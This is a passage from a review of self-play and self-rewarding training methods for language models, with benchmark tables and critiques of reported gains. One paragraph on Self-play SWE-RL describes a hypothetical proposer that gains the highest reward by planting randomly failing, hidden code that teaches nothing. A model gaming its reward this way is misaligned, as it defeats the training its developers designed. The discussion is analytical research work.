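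The average length of an answer also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 units, and Yuan and colleagues warned that graders tend to favour longer answers. When they compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each one, they also preferred the later versions. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) later repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and controlled for length. Over four rounds, answers grew by only about 6% while the win rate rose from 22.92% to 35.49%, so length can't explain the whole effect.

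| Method and source | Starting model | Measure | Start | Score after each round | Gain in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | Average of 6 benchmarks | 58.14 | 60.80, 62.12, 62.97, 63.16 | 2.66, 1.32, 0.85, 0.19 |
| SPIN, Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Average of 10 benchmarks | 48.42 | 48.51, 47.82, 49.33, 48.61, 48.57 | 0.09, −0.69, 1.51, −0.72, −0.04 |
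| SPACE, Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Average of 10 benchmarks | 48.42 | 50.18, 51.48, 51.83, 52.03, 52.43 | 1.76, 1.30, 0.35, 0.20, 0.40 |
| Self-rewarding, Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38%, 20.44% | 5.44, 5.06 |
| Self-rewarding, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 22.92% | 26.93%, 30.38%, 34.87%, 35.49% | 4.01, 3.45, 4.49, 0.62 |

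Only the original SPIN run had gains that kept shrinking over several rounds. Gains in the longer self-rewarding run stopped much more abruptly. Extending its first three gains in a straight line would have given about 39% after the fourth round, more than three points too high. Yuan and colleagues had written that the effect probably saturates, but didn't say when.

Self-rewarding improved general instruction following, which no program can check, but did little for mathematics, a pattern that would have surprised Patel's sceptic. GSM8K accuracy fell from 60.27% to 57.70% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues suggested that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows, and that their starting examples contained little reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responded to the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of its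 reasoning.

### Looking for an answer that no rival beats

Grading out of 5 assumes that a single number can rank all answers. But people's preferences can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, and then no set of scores fits them. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the problem as a game in which two players each write an answer and try to have theirs preferred. Their chances of winning add up to one, so the theory of zero-sum games applies. At the equilibrium, no rival way of answering wins more than half the time on average.

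Their method raises the probability of answers that tend to beat the current model's other answers:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)$$

Here $P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the chance that a judge prefers *y* to a random answer from the current model $\pi_t$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Suppose the model gives two answers equally often and the judge prefers the first to the second 90% of the time. If an answer compared with itself counts as half a win, the first answer has a win rate of 0.7 and the second 0.3. With $\eta$ = 1, the first answer's share rises from 50% to about 60%.

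Wu, Sun and colleagues proved that the average of all the versions approaches the equilibrium, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after *T* rounds. Halving the gap would therefore take four times as many rounds. The proof assumes exact updates, and they tested the latest version rather than the average.

The judge was a separate model with only 0.4 billion parameters. Trained with this judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 38.77% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and a Mistral-7B model reached 28.53%. Wu, Sun and colleagues reported gains of more than 11 points, and said that rival methods trained towards the same judge tended to get worse on other benchmarks while theirs did not. This method's gains are also limited, but by the judge. A model at the equilibrium writes what the judge prefers, which may not be what a careful reader would prefer.

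### Gains that come at a cost

Poor judging can't be the only reason these methods level off. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) used problems with known answers, so their feedback was far more reliable than a model's judgment. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for up to five rounds on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. After the first round, each model wrote 50 answers to every training problem. It then trained on the correct answers, on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or by alternating between the two methods.

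Accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. The weakest model often gained the most. When the models trained only on correct answers, LLaMA-2-7B gained 12.31 points on GSM8K to reach 53.91%, while Llama-3-8B gained 2.65 to reach 69.06%. Programming gains were small under every method, between 0.4 and 4.6 points.

As the models became more accurate on the first attempt, they produced less varied solutions and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems. This is roughly what Schaul's conditions predict. The feedback was good, but coverage narrowed because training kept returning to the same problems and rewarding the solutions the models already found most easily.

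Wu, Li and Liu also found an early sign of which method would work best: the share of correct answers among many samples from the model after its first round. Training on pairs of correct and incorrect answers tended to bring larger gains than training on correct answers alone when this share was high, but the pairs helped little when it was low. They noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast, but a developer could measure the share before running the remaining rounds.

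SPIN, SPACE and these experiments all reuse a fixed list of prompts. In the main self-rewarding experiments, a separate, unchanging model wrote the new prompts. By 2025, researchers were training models to invent their own problems as well.

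## How much do models gain from problems they set themselves?

Patel's believer did not say where a model's increasingly hard tasks would come from. In proposer–solver training, the model writes them itself. The solver attempts each task several times, and a verifier grades each attempt. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns it for tasks of a useful difficulty. Training then updates one or both roles, and the loop repeats with a slightly better solver.

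The loop can fail if unreliable marking teaches the solver mistakes, or if the proposer is rewarded for the wrong kind of difficulty and writes tasks that teach the solver nothing.

### Letting Python mark the answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, put one model in both roles and had it practise only on short Python programs. Every task comes from a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. Suppose the program removes duplicates from a list of numbers and adds up the rest, so that [2, 2, 5] gives 7. The solver can then face any of these tasks:

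- Predict the output. The solver sees the program and [2, 2, 5], and has to answer 7.
- Find an input. The solver sees the program and the number 7. The list [3, 4] is as good an answer as [2, 2, 5], because any input that produces 7 counts.
- Write the program. The solver sees a short description and half of a set of input–output pairs. Its program must also give the right outputs for the other half, so it can't pass by listing the pairs it has seen.

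For the first two task types, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the output. For program-writing tasks, the proposer takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description. The proposer never has to know the answer, so a model can set itself tasks that it cannot yet do and still have a correct answer key. For example, a program with two nested loops is easy to write but hard to trace without running it.

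Python also screens the tasks, rejecting programs that crash or use packages that could damage the machine, and running each program twice to catch random results. Valid tasks go into a store. The proposer sees a few of them each time and has to write something different. Zhao and colleagues supplied one starting program, which returns its input unchanged, and the untrained model wrote the rest of the initial store.

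The training step differs a little from GRPO, which compares several answers to one question. Absolute Zero compares each reward *r* with the average for the same role and the same type of task:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{task, role}}}{\sigma_{\text{task, role}}}$$

Each combination of the two roles and three task types has its own average, making six in total. With a single average, most attempts at writing programs might look bad only because writing programs is harder than predicting outputs.

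### How hard should a task be?

Let *s* be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The proposer's reward in Absolute Zero is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a problem solved in 2 of 8 attempts, *s* is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. With eight attempts, the highest possible reward is 0.875, for a problem solved once. A problem that is never solved gets zero, which removes the incentive to propose unanswerable questions. Kuba and colleagues had to restrain that incentive by other means, because their setup gave such questions the highest reward.

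Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted to do without any outside check, so their system does not know which attempts succeed. It looks at agreement instead. If *a* is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

When the solver gets a problem right in 2 of 8 attempts, the reward depends on its wrong answers. If all six are different, the right answer is the most common one, so *a* is 0.25 and the reward is 0.5. If four of them agree, *a* is 0.5 and the reward is 1, the maximum. The proposer therefore earns more for a question that leads half the attempts to the same wrong answer. R-Zero also penalizes near-duplicates, so a question from a cluster that makes up a tenth of the batch loses 0.1.

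A third reward comes from Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, a system that does have an answer key. It uses the variance of the marks, $v = s(1-s)$, which is highest when half the attempts succeed:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(v - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

With 2 successes in 8, *v* is 0.1875 and the reward is 0.82. Problems the solver gets right about half the time are arguably better for training, because the solver learns from differences between its attempts, and those differences are largest there. The Absolute Zero reward peaks at one success in eight, where *v* is only 0.11.

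Liu, Jin and colleagues compared rewards within their own system, starting from a 4-billion-parameter model with an average score of 35.8%. The score rose to 40.7% with the Absolute Zero reward, 43.6% with R-Zero's and 44.9% with their own. A crude reward that gave equal credit to every task solved at least once and failed at least once reached 41.4%. The definition of useful difficulty can therefore change the score by about four points, though the best-scoring definition was the researchers' own. The ranking might also change if the reference answers came from running Python code. If only one attempt in eight gets a question about a document right, its reference answer may well be wrong, which is much less likely when the answer comes from running a program.

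Difficulty is only a proxy for how much a model learns from a task. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that R-Zero's reward measures how uncertain the solver is, not whether a problem would improve its tool use. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) replaces one solver's uncertainty with disagreement among several solvers.

### Better mathematics from code puzzles

Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a version that had seen more computer code. Both models practised only on code but improved more in mathematics. On three coding benchmarks, the average score rose 3.2 points for the plain model (from 52.0 to 55.2) and 5.0 points for the Coder model (from 56.6 to 61.6). On six mathematics benchmarks, it rose 10.9 points for the plain model (from 27.5 to 38.4) and 15.2 points for the Coder model (from 23.9 to 39.1).

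For comparison, Zhao and colleagues looked at six models that other groups had trained on coding problems chosen by experts. These models' mathematics scores had risen by only 0.65 points on average. That average overstates Absolute Zero's advantage, because four of the six started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's own fine-tuned version, which already scored 37.0 in mathematics and had less room to improve. The two that started from the Coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Absolute Zero's gain of 15.2 points is still three or four times as large as those.

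Absolute Zero took two unpolished models to 38.4 and 39.1, slightly above the 37.0 of the Instruct model, which the developer had trained by ordinary means. Training the plain model on 8,500 human-selected mathematics problems, as the SimpleRL-Zoo project did, gave almost the same result, 38.5. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used 57,000 examples, scored 41.6.

Zhao and colleagues' main claim is that their Coder model beat the best earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points on the average of coding and mathematics (50.4 to 48.6). But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the plain model, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from that starting point. Some of the individual tests are also very small. On AIME 2024, the Coder model's rise from 6.7% to 20.0% was a rise from two problems solved to six, out of 30.

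Larger models gained more. The Coder versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. (A figure in the paper shows 10.5 and 13.5 for the two larger models, but the scores beside them give the lower numbers.) All of the growth with size came from mathematics, where the gains were 7.7, 15.2 and 22.8 points, compared with 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 in coding. About half of the 14-billion model's extra gain in mathematics over the 7-billion model came from its lower starting score, 20.2 against 23.9.

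This pattern does not hold everywhere. When Liu, Jin and colleagues ran Absolute Zero on the newer Qwen3 models, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 4.9 points and the 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, Zhao and colleagues measured a gain of 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points that SimpleRL-Zoo got from human-written problems.

Zhao and colleagues tested how much of this gain comes from training the proposer by repeating the run on the plain 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for the solver only. The overall score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when the proposer was also rewarded, so four fifths of the gain remained. The score was lower still when they stopped showing the proposer its earlier tasks (43.8), left out program-writing tasks (43.8), or kept only output prediction (43.3). For this model, varied tasks mattered more than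 training the proposer to hit the right difficulty. These results fit Schaul's view that coverage is a separate condition.

### When the solver votes on its own answers

R-Zero separately trains two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, using only mathematics questions. In each round, the proposer first trains against a frozen solver and then writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is right. If three to seven of the ten answers match the label, the question goes into the solver's training set. During training, the solver gets a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label. The filter drops easy questions and also many badly posed ones, because the solver's answers to those tend to vary widely.

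Huang and colleagues checked the vote's labels against GPT-4o's answers for 200 questions from each round. The labels were 79% accurate in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions had become harder, as a solver frozen after round one scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third. The vote therefore gets less accurate as the proposer improves. This cannot happen in Absolute Zero because Python runs hard programs as reliably as easy ones.

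The models improved anyway. The project page for *R-Zero* gives average mathematics scores for each round:

- Qwen3-4B-Base went from 42.58 to 48.06, 48.44 and 49.07.
- Qwen3-8B-Base went from 49.18 to 53.39, 53.84 and 54.69.

The first round produced 84% of the smaller model's gain and 76% of the larger model's. Questions from an untrained proposer raised the scores to 44.36 and 51.87, so training the proposer added another 3.7 and 1.5 points in the first round. A fourth round made the smaller model worse.

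Huang and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on human-labelled mathematics problems, with the same settings, and it reached 48.99. With R-Zero it had reached 49.07, even though between 21% and 37% of the labels were wrong, depending on the round. This would be very hard to explain if the model had been learning mainly from the labels. It seems more likely that much of the gain comes from the model giving its best existing answer more consistently, which a majority vote rewards directly. Training on the human-labelled problems after two rounds of R-Zero raised the score further, to 51.34.

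Mathematics practice also raised scores on broader tests. In the 2026 version of the paper, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on three general reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.34 to 31.15, a gain of 4.81 points. The abstract reports a gain of 7.54 points for general reasoning, which matches an older average on the project page. That average included mathematics and used a score of 37.38% for the untrained model on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions from many subjects. The 2026 version lists the same untrained model at 50.58% on MMLU-Pro.

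### What outside material adds

Absolute Zero and R-Zero train without any human questions. Language Self-Play, by Kuba and colleagues, does the same for general instructions, where running Python code or taking a vote can't determine which answer is best. However, its reward model was trained on examples of human preferences.

GPT-4o judged the trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the original on AlpacaEval. The original wins, ties and loses against itself equally often, so a model that is no better should win a third of the comparisons. The model trained with Language Self-Play won 40.6%, and the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on existing prompts won 40.9%. Adding self-play after the ordinary training raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%, while adding the purely competitive version, which has no score for quality, lowered it to 40.0%.

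The proposer's questions got harder during training, but mostly because the later ones called for things nobody could do. After 500 steps, it generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones in their approach to project work. After 1,000 steps, it generated a request for instructions for building a submarine that dives to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500 steps, the task was to create a new programming language, a mixture of Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters.

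In SPICE, one model plays both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents, writes a question about it and takes the answer from the text. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. In one example, the passage gives the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. Early in training, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later, it invented an alien moon that produces perfect eclipses and asked how far away the star was, so the solver had to work out a ratio.

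| Average score on 11 benchmarks | Base model | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed stronger proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

Liu, Jin and colleagues ran all of these comparisons themselves. The stronger proposer was a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote questions but was not trained. It came close to SPICE on the smallest Qwen model but fell well behind on the other models, so training a proposer along with its solver can help more than using a stronger proposer that stays fixed.

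Documents account for less than half of SPICE's gain on the 4-billion-parameter model. In a separate comparison, the model rose from 35.8% to 40.7% with self-play alone and to 43.9% with documents as well, so self-play added about five points and the documents about three more.

Human examples are another way to anchor the proposer. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) added them to R-Zero and called the result R-Few. The proposer sees zero to five human-checked questions before writing each new one, and the solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions of medium difficulty. Despite the name, R-Few used about 2,300 or 11,600 human examples, which were 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000.

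On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero averaged 48.2 over nine benchmarks, while R-Few averaged 49.9 with its smaller data set and 50.7 with its larger one. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the scores were 53.7, 55.1 and 56.7. General-Reasoner, trained on the whole collection, scored 56.0 on the 8B model, and Yu and colleagues emphasise that R-Few beat it with a twentieth of the data. That lead depends on one mathematics competition test, on which R-Few was 7.5 points ahead. On the other eight benchmarks, General-Reasoner averaged a tenth of a point higher. Matching General-Reasoner with so much less data is still impressive, but on the 4B model General-Reasoner kept a clear lead, with 54.3.

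Other systems get their outside material from a search engine, as in Search Self-play, or from generated environments, as in SPADE.

### How far the gains can be compared

| Method | Base model | Verifier | Human input | Score before and after | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Python | One trivial program | 39.8 → 46.8, code and mathematics | 48.6 with 57,000 curated examples |
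| Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Python | One trivial program | 40.2 → 50.4, code and mathematics | 44.3 with 22,000 curated coding problems |
| R-Zero, Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Majority vote | No questions or labels | 42.6 → 49.1, mathematics | 49.0 with labelled problems |
| Language Self-Play, Kuba and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Reward model | Preferences behind the reward model | 33.3% → 40.6%, wins against the base model | 40.9% with existing prompts |
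| SPICE, Liu, Jin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Answer taken from a document | 20,000 documents | 35.8 → 44.9, 11 benchmarks | 39.5 with R-Zero |
| R-Few, Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Majority vote and human labels | About 11,600 questions | 41.9 → 50.7, nine benchmarks | 48.2 with R-Zero |

Ranking the methods by the gains in this table would be a mistake, because the benchmarks differ and so do the scores that different groups report for the same untrained model. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Huang and colleagues measured OctoThinker-3B, a model derived from Llama, at 73.69% before training and 75.80% after Absolute Zero. Liu, Jin and colleagues measured 44.3% before and 75.8% after. The reported gain was therefore 2.1 points in one case and 31.5 in the other, entirely because the scores before training differed.

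A likely reason is that untrained models are sensitive to how a question is presented. They may be able to produce the right answer but keep writing after it, or fail to put it where the grading program checks. Almost any reinforcement learning fixes this within a few steps, and the improvement is then counted as a gain in reasoning. This makes final scores more reliable than gains, and comparisons within one paper more reliable than comparisons between papers.

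### Is a verifier needed, and do the skills stay narrow?

Absolute Zero fits well with the view of Patel's sceptic that self-play needs answers a program can check. R-Zero fits less well because nothing outside the model checked its answers, but it still needed questions with one short answer that ten attempts could agree on. Huang and colleagues say this is why creative writing and dialogue remain out of reach.

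SPICE shows that a model setting its own problems needs something to check its answers against, but that mathematics and code are not the only sources. It takes the reference answers from documents, so the questions can be about biology or law as easily as algebra, and responses can still be marked by a simple comparison. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score for general reasoning rose from about 28 to 35.

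Language Self-Play is the clearest exception, because it improved open-ended answers that no program can mark. Its result still depended heavily on the reward model that scored the answers. When Kuba and colleagues used an earlier reward model, rewards rose during training but AlpacaEval results did not improve, both with self-play and with ordinary training on existing prompts. They acknowledge that the quality of the reward model's judgment limits how good the trained model can become.

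The expectation that self-play would teach only narrow skills was less accurate. Models trained with Absolute Zero practise predicting what Python programs return, and they also improved at competition mathematics, which has no obvious connection to that task. Two other groups found this as well as the inventors. On the Qwen3 models, Huang and colleagues measured mathematics gains of about 4 points from Absolute Zero. The scores from Liu, Jin and colleagues imply gains of 4 and 6. These are much smaller than the original gains of 10.9 and 15.2. On the Llama-derived models, Huang and colleagues found gains of less than one point. None of this strictly contradicts Sutskever, who was thinking of agents that compete with each other when he called self-play too narrow. The proposer in Absolute Zero earns nothing for an impossible task, so its role is closer to a demanding teacher's than to an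 opponent's.

The skills also appear to be less general than the averages suggest, with most of the improvement in the area covered by the proposer's documents. Liu, Jin and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice, giving the proposer only mathematical documents the first time and only general ones the second. Mathematical documents raised the mathematics average by about 13 points and the general average by about 2. General documents raised the general average by about 9 points and the mathematics average by about 4.

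## What has self-play added in programming and formal proof?

Patel's sceptic and Schaul both expected self-play to do best where a program can check the answers, and programming and formal proof are the clearest cases. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, and a program called Lean checks formal proofs. A model can therefore attempt millions of tasks and have every attempt checked without human help. No such program exists for proofs in ordinary language, so researchers have to train models to judge them.

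Both kinds of check have gaps. Tests cover only the inputs that someone chose, so a sorting function that wrongly drops repeated numbers will pass if no test list contains any. Lean cannot check whether a theorem is worth proving. "If *n* is even, then *n* + 0 + 0 is even" is true, but proving it would teach a solver almost nothing. Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) sampled 5,000 mathematics problems that had been machine-translated into Lean, and kept only 3,323 after a language model flagged the rest as unprovable because of translation errors. These gaps matter more in self-play than in ordinary training, because the model also writes the tasks.

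### Planting bugs in real software

Absolute Zero's proposer wrote short Python puzzles. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Meta, used real software instead. One 32-billion-parameter model played both proposer and solver. It was given a software project that was ready to run, but no bug reports or instructions for testing it.

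1. The proposer explores the project, works out how to run its tests, and writes a script that does so.
2. It breaks the program by deleting code or undoing an old change, then removes or weakens tests that would reveal the damage.
3. Automatic checks confirm that the tests pass on the original program, that enough of them fail on the broken one, and that the weakened tests hide some of the failures. Every file the proposer changed must also contribute to the bug.
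4. The solver receives the broken program and the test changes in reverse, which show what the program should do. The system first deletes the project's history, so that the solver cannot look up the old code.
5. The system restores the original tests and runs them on the repaired program. The solver earns +1 if they all pass and −1 otherwise.
6. A failed repair can become a new task, because a program with a botched fix in it resembles the mistakes that programmers make.

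If *s* is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the solver makes eight attempts at a bug, the proposer's reward is 0.775 if one attempt succeeds and 0.1 if four do. The proposer can't control the exact number of successes, and making a bug harder raises the risk that no attempt succeeds. The proposer's average reward is therefore highest for bugs that the solver repairs about one time in five.

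After 150 training steps, the model solved about 52 more of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified (10.4 percentage points) and about 57 more of the 731 harder problems in SWE-Bench Pro (7.8 points). Both benchmarks describe the problem in English, but the solver had seen only tests during self-play, so the skill carried over to a different kind of instruction.

Wei and colleagues also trained the same model on the same projects with human-written issues and tests, for the same number of steps. Self-play stayed ahead on both benchmarks throughout, so extra training can't explain its lead. The standard error for a comparison on SWE-bench Verified is about two points, so a lead of less than about four points at a single checkpoint could be chance. A lead that lasts for the whole run is more convincing, although successive checkpoints of one run are not independent. The sceptic's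 forecast covers a gain in a checkable field, but it doesn't explain why bugs the model planted itself would be better practice than issues people wrote.

The source of the gain is less clear. Training only on planting bugs made the model worse at solving problems. Training only on repairs, with bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, helped less than training on both. But when Wei and colleagues rewarded the proposer only for passing the checks, regardless of the solver's success rate, the results hardly changed. They suspect that the success rate is too noisy, and a single number too little information, for the proposer to learn what makes a bug hard. If so, tying the reward to the solver's success rate, the feature most like AlphaZero's evenly matched opponent, contributed almost nothing. The benefit would then have come from a steady supply of new bugs and from learning how each project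 works in order to break it.

The instructions to the proposer mattered too. When told only to introduce a bug, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing these removals with reversals of old changes worked best.

Wei and colleagues advise against playing this game to its equilibrium. A capable enough proposer could insert code that fails at random four times in five, then scramble the program so that the solver can't find that code. The solver would succeed one time in five whatever it did, and the proposer would earn its highest reward without either of them learning anything. A proposer could also get stuck on one kind of task, such as multiplication, and just keep making the numbers longer. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the proposer close to its original instructions and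 to varied real code. In chess, by contrast, more self-play should bring both players closer to perfect play.

### Keeping the bugs realistic

Self-play SWE-RL depends on tests that programmers had already written. *Learning to Solve and Verify* describes Sol-Ver, a system that removes this need by training one model to write both programs and tests, with better tests leading to better programs. But the model can make the same mistake in both. For example, it may write a program that returns 2 as the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a test that expects 2, although the right answer is 2.5. Much like R-Zero's majority vote, passing such a test shows only that the model's outputs are consistent, not that they are correct.

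Even with reliable tests, self-play can drift toward tasks that aren't useful. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model both to plant bugs in short Python programs, as the proposer, and to repair them, as the solver. The proposer earned the full reward if the solver repaired a bug in one, two or three of four attempts. The solver kept getting better at repairing the proposer's bugs, but its success on realistic bugs rose early in training and then fell. A planted bug only has to break a test, and it can do that in many ways that no programmer would by accident.

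Choi and colleagues anchored the process with 900 reference bugs, which came from people, language models, and people editing a model's faulty program. The proposer earned a bonus when its changes resembled those in the reference bugs, and the solver sometimes practised on the reference bugs themselves. On 127 separate tasks, each with four buggy versions, the average repair rate was 25.8% before training, 29.1% after plain self-play and 36.1% after anchored self-play. Training only the solver, also with the reference bugs, reached 27.9%, so the bugs weren't enough on their own. Self-play with only the bonus added reached 30.9%, and self-play with only the practice added reached 29.5%.

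With ten attempts per bug, anchored self-play raised the success rate from 43.8% to 57.2%, a bigger gain than with one attempt. So the model did more than produce its usual repairs more consistently, though ten attempts are too few to rule out that it could occasionally make the new repairs before self-play.

About three quarters of anchoring's advantage over plain self-play came from the two sets of model-written bugs. On human-written bugs, the improvement from 63.7% to 65.0% amounts to one or two of the 127 bugs. On DebugBench, an outside collection of 1,340 buggy Python programs, the untrained model repaired 55.0%, plain self-play 58.7% and anchored self-play 60.3%. Anchoring seems to have helped mainly with the kinds of bugs it used as anchors.

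The evidence for the drift is somewhat inconsistent. Choi and colleagues report that plain self-play got worse on human-written bugs, but in their main results the model trained this way repaired 63.7% of them, up from 58.3% before training. They chose checkpoints using separate validation tasks, so the 63.7% probably comes from before the decline. Another table lists 31.7% for the same method on the same kind of bug, with no explanation for the difference.

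### Working towards problems the model cannot solve

*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) guides the proposer toward specific hard problems. From 601 programming problems in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from programming contests, it selects as "goalposts" the 146 that the model never solved in 100 attempts, either before training or at any saved checkpoint of several ordinary reinforcement learning runs. The proposer reads a goalpost and writes an easier problem, called a lemma, which the system accepts if the solver succeeds 30% to 70% of the time. The proposer then writes a harder version of the lemma, called a lift, without seeing the goalpost again. The system accepts a lift if the solver succeeds 10% to 50% of the time.

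One goalpost is to find the largest number of cells that a man in iron armour can reach on a grid from a single starting point, given that he cannot move once he is next to a magnet. The proposer's lemma was to find the largest connected group of open cells in a maze. Its lift added diagonal connections, which made the problem harder but no closer to the goalpost. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that models often borrow a problem's surface details or add constraints instead of isolating the underlying idea.

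Jana and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter model on 216 newer LiveCodeBench problems, with 20 attempts at each. It solved 29.7% before training, 31.2% after Absolute Zero's training and 33.7% after training with GASP's goalposts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on all 601 human-written problems gave 33.1%, about one problem fewer than GASP, but did slightly better than GASP on single attempts. GASP followed by training on the human problems in every round gave 34.5%. Jana and colleagues used the test problems to pick the best checkpoint from each of their own runs, which probably raises the three scores from those runs a little.

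In three training runs, GASP solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at least once, though it often failed at the next checkpoint on a problem it had just solved. The Absolute Zero model solved none, but Jana and colleagues had used that model to filter out problems it could solve, so the comparison is circular. A fairer comparison is with a simplified GASP that skipped the lemma, an easier first step, and went straight to hard problems. It solved only two goalposts, so the lemma probably helped.

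### What does training the proposer add?

*CompassPlay* (2026) reports a control that most self-play experiments lack. It repeats Absolute Zero's coding practice with the same 7-billion-parameter model, once training only the solver and once also rewarding the proposer for difficulty. It then replaces the difficulty reward with one based on what a task would teach. Training on a task changes the model's parameters in some direction, given by the gradient *g*. The proposer earns

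$$r = \frac{\langle g_{\text{task}},\, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{task}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

where $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the average gradient for 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. The reward is 1 if the task would change the model in the same direction as those problems, 0 if the two directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Test | Before training | Only the solver trained | Proposer rewarded for difficulty | Proposer guided by outside examples |
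|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair, Qwen model, Choi and colleagues | 25.8 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 36.1 |
| Code repair, DeepSeek model, Choi and colleagues | 20.2 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 30.5 |
| Three coding benchmarks, *CompassPlay* | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| Five mathematics benchmarks, *CompassPlay* | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench with 20 attempts, Jana and colleagues | 29.7 | – | 31.2 | 33.7 |

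Rewarding the proposer for difficulty changed the score by −0.7 to +1.9 points compared with training the solver alone. Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference, 1.4 points, in their test of Absolute Zero. Guidance from outside examples added a further 1.5 to 8.9 points. The solver-only results in *CompassPlay* come from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence, but the pattern recurs across three research groups and agrees with the reward experiment in Self-play SWE-RL.

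A large part of these gains comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on problems the model wrote itself. Most of the rest comes from telling the proposer something about the tasks people care about. The sceptic predicted only part of this. Checkable answers led to gains, but checking the answers did not keep the questions useful. Schaul's separate condition of coverage describes that problem better.

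### Growing new theorems from proved ones

The standard way to train a model on formal proofs is expert iteration. In *Goedel-Prover* (2025), for example, a model writes 16 proofs for each of about 1.78 million statements, and Lean checks them. The system keeps one correct proof of each proved statement, trains the base model on these proofs, and repeats the process with the improved model. Statements that the model never proves add nothing to the training data. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024) reports using more than 20,000 CPU days of search to prove or disprove 17% of one large collection of statements, and concludes that going further would take more search and better algorithms.

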